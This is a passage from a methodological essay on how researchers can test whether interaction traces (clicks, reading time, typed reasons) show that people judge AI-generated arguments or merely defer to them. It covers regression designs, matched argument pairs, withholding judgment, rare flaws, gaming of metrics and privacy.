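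These rates cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, and rewards may have changed who opened it. Accuracy across everyone with access to the chatbot avoids that problem. With rewards, it rose from 68.5% to 81.0% when the chatbot was right and from 30.7% to 45.5% when it was wrong, but these figures include people who solved the puzzle without looking at the chatbot's answer. On a puzzle with no chatbot available, accuracy rose even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. A large part of the benefit may therefore have come from solving puzzles better, which makes wrong answers easy to reject. Solving the problem oneself is a sound way to evaluate an answer to a short puzzle, but readers often ask for an argument because they can't easily construct one themselves.

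Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so either could have produced the improvement. A reward gives people a reason to think harder, and feedback can also teach them about the errors. The chatbot's wrong answers were always the tempting ones, so a person who learned that the obvious answer was wrong could start to distrust obvious answers. Distrusting them works well on a test where every planted error is a tempting answer. It would help the officer only if the flaws in her AI's arguments were as similar to one another, and few workplaces could provide such feedback.

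The size of the effect is still encouraging. It suggests that people often accept wrong answers because of how they approach the task, not because of a fixed limit on their ability. Even with rewards and feedback, though, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". When people opened the chat and the AI's answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count each of these cases as surrender. They infer the process from the outcome. Some of these people may have worked through the rationale and found it convincing, as the officer did with her argument. Others may have accepted right answers without thinking, and the measure doesn't count them. To distinguish surrender from an honest mistake, researchers would need a record of what people did between seeing the answer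 and entering their own.

### Asking for help

When the AI appears only on request, how often someone asks for it is a process trace. Shaw and Nave call people who opened the chat no more than once "Independents". In the second experiment, without a time limit, Independents got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Frequent users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which averages to 50.2% if the two were equally common. Independents were therefore about as accurate overall, but their accuracy depended much less on the chatbot.

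The Independents' advantage would disappear with a better chatbot. If it were right nine times in ten, frequent users would get about 74% right at the same rates. The two groups had almost identical scores on a short intelligence test, and the clearest difference between them was that frequent users trusted AI more. Declining to ask therefore reflects attitude at least as much as judgment, and it can't show how well someone would judge an answer they never saw.

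The timing of a request may be more informative, since the timing of access mattered in the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues. Someone who writes down a partial solution before asking can compare it with the AI's answer.

### Complying without thinking

People can complete any forced step without doing the thinking that the designer wants. They can wait out a timer in another browser tab, type "unsure" as a first answer, pick the first option in a list, or paste the AI's sentence into the box for reasons. The log still records the step as completed. If people can't continue without completing the step, the completion rate will be 100% whether or not they did the thinking.

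The content of responses can show behaviour that the completion rate does not. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for choosing, on more than 55% of questions, to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. All 49 had an accuracy of zero. The researchers could recognise this behaviour because the lists included several ingredients missing from the picture. If every option had been on the plate, these responses would have looked like ordinary mistakes.

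Excluding such people is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether thinking helps, but a designer can't exclude users. If the same share of users, about 19%, clicked through without looking, the 19-point gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong would shrink to about 15 points.

Designers could use the same method for arguments. After the speed-limit argument, they might ask readers which of four claims most needs support, and include one that the argument never makes. A reader who chooses that claim probably has not read the text. Choosing one of the other three once is weak evidence of reading, because a random click would do so 75% of the time. But over ten arguments, someone clicking at random would have only about a 6% chance of never choosing a claim that the argument doesn't make.

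Typed reasons can reveal more if they are specific. "Clear and well explained" could describe any argument. To test for specificity, a researcher could shuffle the reasons a person wrote for ten arguments and ask someone else to match each reason to its argument. If the matches are no better than chance, the reasons contain no evidence that the person evaluated anything. Specific reasons may still just repeat the AI's text, so the researcher should also look for something the text did not supply, such as a comparison with neighbouring towns. This check fails if the person asked another chatbot to write the reason.

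Doing more than the interface requires is another sign of engagement. In the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people had to consider the assumption behind only one step of each plan, but on average they considered several. Some may have been curious or hoping for the bonus the researchers offered for good feedback. The researchers did not report whether people who examined more steps found more flaws.

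One participant in the separate interviews came closer to showing that a forced step had led to a judgment. This participant had skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking it. When prompted about assumptions, they went back to one step of the plan and said that the AI seemed to assume it had information that the source document did not contain. They made this specific objection only after the prompt, but the prompt included a list of possible assumptions, so the objection may have begun as one of those options.

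## How to test whether a trace reflects judgment or only effort

The test for a click, a reading time, a spoken objection or an edit is whether readers accept sound arguments more often than unsound ones by a wider margin when the trace is present. A regression can test this while accounting for differences between readers and between arguments.

### The regression

The outcome is whether a person accepts an argument. The equation uses the logit of the probability p that they accept it, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.1 when p is 75%.

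logit P(accept) = a + b(sound) + c(trace) + d(sound × trace) + person + item

"Sound" is +½ for a sound argument and −½ for an unsound one. "Trace" is 1 if the person opened a source for that argument and 0 if not. It could also be a quantity such as log reading time. The person term accounts for some people accepting more arguments, sound or unsound, and the item term accounts for some arguments being more convincing than others.

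With this coding, c is the difference in acceptance that goes with the trace, averaged over sound and unsound arguments, so it captures general scepticism when it is negative. The coefficient d is the difference in discrimination. It has to be positive if the trace reflects independent evaluation. Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.6, c = −0.5 and d = 0.8. These invented coefficients imply the following acceptance rates for a typical reader and argument:

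| | No source opened | Source opened | Source opened, if d were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept sound arguments | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Accept unsound arguments | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| Gap | 13 points | 33 points | 15 points |

A negative c is not necessarily bad, because a reader who rejects more unsound arguments and still accepts as many sound ones will also have one. Any harm shows up only in the effect on sound arguments, c + d/2, which here is just −0.1. The effect on unsound arguments, c − d/2, is −0.9. In the last column, the reader has become more sceptical without judging any better, and accepts far fewer sound arguments.

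The gap in that column still grows by two points because log-odds, like d′, are not always consistent with the gap in points. The two groups of readers in the opening section both had gaps of 20 points, yet they would produce a d of −0.37. An analyst should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data.

Misinformation researchers use nearly the same test. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend testing for an interaction between whether a headline is true and whether the person received the intervention, usually measured as a difference in average ratings. They then look at true and false headlines separately, because either more belief in true headlines or less belief in false ones can produce the same interaction. When they re-analysed seven studies, they found cases where belief in false headlines fell significantly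 but belief in true ones fell just as much.

*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends signal detection models that allow for individual differences. If the analyst replaces the logit with the probit, b becomes d′ for verdicts without the trace, and d becomes the change in d′.

The analyst should also let b vary between people. Otherwise the model treats 20 verdicts from one good judge as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

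### Other reasons for a positive d

More able people may check more. For example, the habitual clickers in the Theta experiment may have been more able to begin with. The person term in the equation does not correct for this, because it adjusts only for how much someone accepts, not for how well they discriminate. Liu and colleagues list time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise among the factors that could cause the behaviour they associate with overreliance.

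Differences between arguments can also distort d for reading time. Hard arguments take longer to read and people judge them less accurately, which would normally lower d and could hide a real benefit. But an argument can also take longer because it presents its evidence in full, and the extra detail may expose the flaw. Longer reading times would then accompany better discrimination even if every reader spent the same effort on each sentence. Comparing different people's times on the same argument removes this problem.

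People may also check something because they already doubt it, which could have happened in the Theta experiment. In that case, the log shows a check followed by a correct rejection, even though the reader noticed the flaw before checking.

This last possibility matters more if a designer plans to make everyone click, because the requirement is useful only if clicking itself helps. If the designer only wants to know which verdicts to trust, a click that results from a well-founded doubt is still useful because it indicates good judgment.

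### Better judges or better verdicts

A trace may distinguish good judges from poor ones without showing which of their verdicts are right. In a hypothetical example, a careful reader and a casual reader each judge 100 unsound arguments. Both accept 90% of sound arguments, whether or not they check.

| | Careful reader | Casual reader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound arguments checked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
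| Accepted after a check | 24 (30%) | 14 (70%) | 38 (38%) |
| Unsound arguments not checked | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Accepted without a check | 6 (30%) | 56 (70%) | 62 (62%) |

In the combined data, checking is associated with accepting far fewer unsound arguments (d is about 1.0), but neither reader judges any better on the arguments they check. A manager could use the clicks to guess which reader is careful, but warning a reader whenever they accept an unchecked argument would be no more useful than warning them at random.

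Checking can improve everyone's judgment even when the people who check most are the worst judges. This may happen because weak readers need to check more.

To separate the two questions, the analyst splits the trace into each person's average and the deviation from that average on each argument:

d(sound × trace) becomes d₁(sound × person's average) + d₂(sound × deviation).

The c term splits in the same way. A positive d₁ means people who check more are better judges, and a positive d₂ means people judge better on the arguments they check than on the ones they don't. In the example, d₁ is about 2.8 and d₂ is zero. Even a positive d₂ doesn't show that checking helps, because doubt can come before the check within one person too.

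Many datasets can't support this split. Liu and colleagues had only one overreliance score per person for each task, so their patterns can show that people who overrely more behave differently, but not that someone makes mistakes at the moments when they paste or hesitate.

### Measuring ability and encouraging checks

The analyst can control for differences in ability by measuring ability first. Readers judge a set of arguments without AI or sources, and the analyst adds their score, multiplied by "sound", to the regression. If d shrinks towards zero, much of its original value probably reflected ability.

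The score has to be precise, and short tests of this kind usually aren't. As Peh and colleagues explain in a review of testing methods, how well someone does on one realistic task only weakly predicts how well they do on another. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k similar items, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If r is 0.15, five arguments give a reliability of only 0.47, and it takes 23 to reach 0.8. With a five-argument test, much of the difference in ability would remain in d.

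Randomly encouraging people to check arguments accounts for both ability and prior doubt, because chance decides who is encouraged. Suppose a prompt raises the share of arguments that people check from 25% to 45% and widens the gap in acceptance by 4 points. If the prompt affects the gap only by causing checks, each additional check widened it by 4 / 0.20 = 20 points among people the prompt persuaded to check.

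That condition is hard to meet, because asking people to verify an answer, or forcing them to pause, can make them warier even if they never click anything. A better design might keep the wording the same and vary the effort needed to check, putting the source one click away for some arguments and three clicks away for others. Randomizing the number of clicks within each person's session also accounts for differences between people.

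Aslett and colleagues used such encouragement in their first experiment on news searches, where it made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, people rated misinforming videos as less credible after an internet search (1.9, down from 2.2). This looks like the opposite result, but a general loss of trust in videos would produce the same fall.

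Incomplete logs can undo some of the benefit of randomization. In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recovered browsing data for 91% of the evaluations of false articles in the control group but only 73% in the group that had to search, probably because of technical differences in the browser extension. They rightly kept everyone's answers in the main comparison, because the people whose logs survive may differ from the rest.

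### Predicting new people and new tasks

A trace that separates good verdicts from bad ones in one dataset may fail in the next. The usual safeguard is to fit a model on some of the data and test it on the rest, but the result depends on how the analyst divides the data. If the same person appears in both parts, the model can identify them by their reading speed or pupil size and predict well because they are usually right, without having learned anything about judgment. Sun and colleagues avoided this by testing their gaze models on new people.

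In the same study, participants answered questions before the task about themselves, their experience with AI and their trust in technology. These answers predicted correct decisions at least as well as gaze in all seven types of model, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.64, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 for gaze. A person's answers are the same for every claim they judge, so the answers can distinguish between people but not between one person's verdicts. Since gaze predicted no better, it probably carried little information about individual verdicts. However, both sets of predictions were weak, and most of the differences between them were small.

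Testing a model on new tasks is more demanding than testing it on new people. Typing and deleting were associated with more overreliance in one of Liu and colleagues' tasks and less in another, so a model trained on one task would have made wrong predictions on the other. Anyone who wants to apply a trace to arguments should fit the model on some arguments and test it on others with different subjects and kinds of flaw.

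### Arguments with no agreed answer

All of these tests require knowing which arguments are sound, and people often disagree about that, especially in philosophy. A researcher can avoid this problem by using matched versions of an argument that differ in a single step, like those suggested earlier for reading times and edits. The example below concerns determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

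| | Intact version | Broken version |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | If determinism is true, nobody could have acted otherwise. | The same |
| Premise | People are responsible for an act only if they could have acted otherwise. | People are responsible for an act if they could have acted otherwise. |
| Conclusion | If determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. | The same |

Philosophers dispute both premises of the intact version, so they don't agree on whether it is sound. But they can agree that its conclusion follows from its premises. They can also agree that the broken version's conclusion doesn't follow, because its premises leave open that people might be responsible for some other reason. The researcher therefore asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and in the regression "sound" means "intact".

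Each reader sees one version, chosen at random. Both versions have the same conclusion, so a difference in acceptance can't come from readers liking the conclusion. Readers may still disagree with the intended answer for a good reason. In ordinary English, "if" sometimes means "only if", and a charitable reader might correct the flawed premise without noticing, so a pilot test should ask people to restate the premise in their own words.

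Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) show how useful such pairs can be, although their judges were five language models, not people. In 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or violated exactly one. A customer review exposing the violation was always on screen. The researchers varied how elaborately the assistant described its checking.

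The judges caught more than 99% of the violations regardless of how detailed the description was. But as it grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. This judge would have scored almost perfectly on a test that contained only flawed recommendations. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection of a flawed recommendation named the requirement it violated, and 98% did. A study of arguments should likewise record whether readers name the flaw, since a reader can reject the broken version because they dislike determinism.

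Experts should confirm the flaws without knowing which version is which. Aslett and colleagues had six professional fact-checkers rate each article as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine, and used the most common verdict as the label. With six raters and three options, as few as three people may have chosen that verdict. For philosophical arguments, the panel should include people who disagree about the conclusion, and its members should name the step that fails as well as give a verdict.

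Requiring unanimity tends to skew the sample toward the most obvious flaws. A researcher could keep disputed cases as a separate set, label them by majority verdict, and check whether d is similar there.

### Leaving room for "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to an argument is to withhold judgment. If readers can only accept or reject, some verdicts will be guesses, which weaken any relation between a trace and how well readers tell good arguments from bad. Letting readers withhold judgment helps only if they use the option, and they seem much less likely to do so when an AI supplies an answer.

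*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose a model that got these details wrong almost every time. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined.

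| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Saved AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| The same, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also much surer of their answers (75.9 against 29.6 on a 100-point scale). Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less when they had the choice and made those with AI more accurate, but it did little to restore their willingness to withhold answers. In the fourth row, people with money at stake lost an average of about half a cent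 per question without AI and about 6 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. That is true in hindsight, but the participants had no way of knowing it. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about films has a reason to answer instead of declining. The experiments also lacked questions on which the AI was reliably right, so they can't show whether people withheld judgment on the right questions. Guay and colleagues make the same objection to studies that use only false headlines.

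The officer followed the same course as in this finding, from "unsure" before she saw the AI's argument to acceptance afterwards. Researchers should therefore record withholding judgment separately from rejection, for both sound and unsound arguments. They can keep acceptance as the outcome of the main regression and fit a second one for withholding. If people who open more sources withhold judgment more often on flawed arguments but not on sound ones, that is further evidence that the trace reflects judgment.

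Researchers should also be careful about what else they ask participants. People without AI withheld answers much less often in the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating question encouraged guessing. People withheld answers more often again when the question was dropped, although this compares separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups.

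### Rare and subtle flaws

In most experiments, a quarter to a half of the AI's answers are wrong, which makes d much easier to estimate. Using the invented coefficients above, if half the arguments were flawed and half were checked, a study would need about 920 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.8. If only one argument in twenty were flawed, it would need about 4,400. Both figures are minimums, because they leave out the extra uncertainty from repeated verdicts by the same people on the same arguments.

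People may also judge differently when flaws are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images resembling luggage X-rays for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later work by the same group attributed much of the effect to a shift in threshold, which made people more willing to answer "nothing there". The study of identity documents mentioned earlier found a much smaller effect of rarity, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the task.

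If rarity changes only the threshold, d should be the same in the office as in the laboratory. But rarity could also change what a check involves. Someone who has opened 50 sources and found nothing wrong may open the next one without reading it, and the click would then be weaker evidence of judgment than it was in the experiment.

Planted flaws may also be more obvious than the ones a model leaves in its own arguments. Peh and colleagues tested a current commercial model in October 2026 and found that it noticed two conflicting figures in its materials in all ten runs. When it had the source, it also corrected every error in a draft in all 15 runs. A model that good at finding contradictions probably leaves fewer in its own arguments, and the remaining flaws are likely to be subtler than a population figure that contradicts the next sentence. The faults they did find varied greatly in frequency.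 On one task, adding six facts to the materials cut a typical fault from nine runs in ten to four in ten.

Researchers could get more realistic flaws by collecting arguments that a current model got wrong, having experts locate the bad step, and writing a repaired version to use as the intact one. This takes longer than breaking sound arguments, and they would have to repeat it as models change. A sensible compromise is to estimate d in sessions where these flaws are frequent, then run a smaller number of long sessions where they are rare to see whether people still catch them after a check.

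### When people know what is counted

A trace that passes all these tests can stop being good evidence of judgment as soon as people have a reason to produce it. Suppose half of all readers evaluate an argument, and 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't open its source. A click then raises the probability that a reader evaluated the argument from 50% to 80%. After an employer announces that it will count clicks, 95% of those who evaluate the argument and 85% of those who don't open the source, so a click raises the probability only to 53%. The share of readers who open the source rises from 50% to 90% with no improvement in their judgment.

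Some employees fake activity when their employers monitor it. In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to seem at work. Presence at a desk is easier to fake than judgment, but a click on a source is at least as easy to fake as presence. Paid online participants also take shortcuts when nobody monitors their clicks, as some did in the experiment on carbohydrates.

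Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but leave time out of the score, because someone who submits the AI's work unread will always be fastest. Rewarding slowness would be no better, since anyone can leave a page open without working.

Their method for finding loopholes in test questions would also work for traces. They define a "cheap strategy" as a way of answering that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested, such as pasting the task into the AI and sending back its reply. Ten of their 16 questions held up against pasting, but only three of those ten held up in every condition against the strongest such strategies they could construct. For traces, these strategies would include opening every link in a background tab, scrolling at a steady speed and swapping synonyms in a draft. Before rewarding a trace, an employer should have people try such strategies and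 see how high the resulting traces score.

A few failed attempts at cheating are weak evidence that a test is hard to cheat. If a strategy fails in all of n independent attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 45% after five attempts and doesn't fall below 10% until the 29th.

Automatic interventions can have a similar effect to rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could highlight facts to verify when a user pastes often, or limit scrolling speed when a user scrolls fast. Users who find this annoying may learn to avoid it by pasting smaller pieces or scrolling more slowly, without reading any more carefully.

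Understanding of one's own work is harder to fake. In the test that Peh and colleagues are developing, candidates submit their work, lose access to the AI, and then answer questions about what they submitted. The researchers cite earlier work in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. A reviewer who accepted the speed-limit argument could likewise be asked, with the text hidden, what evidence would have undermined it. Staff would also have much less reason to fake traces if their employer used them only to compare interfaces and never to assess individuals.

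### The privacy cost

The most informative traces are also among those that expose the most private information. A count of searches discloses little, but an analyst needs the words of the query to see whether someone looked for evidence against the AI's claim. Those words may reveal an illness, a political doubt or a gap in professional knowledge. From the officer's log, her employer could see exactly which part of the council's policy she questioned.

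Participants in the studies by Aslett and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues consented to detailed logging. Employees are less free to refuse when a manager asks for the same access, and they may avoid looking up anything embarrassing, which would reduce the checking that the log is supposed to measure.

Removing names from a log offers limited protection, because the stable reading and gaze habits that let a model recognise a participant across trials could also help someone identify that person. It is safer to process the log on the participant's own device and send only a few results, such as whether they opened the page with the relevant evidence. However, the designer then has to decide in advance which page that is, and nobody can later find a good check that the designer hadn't thought of.
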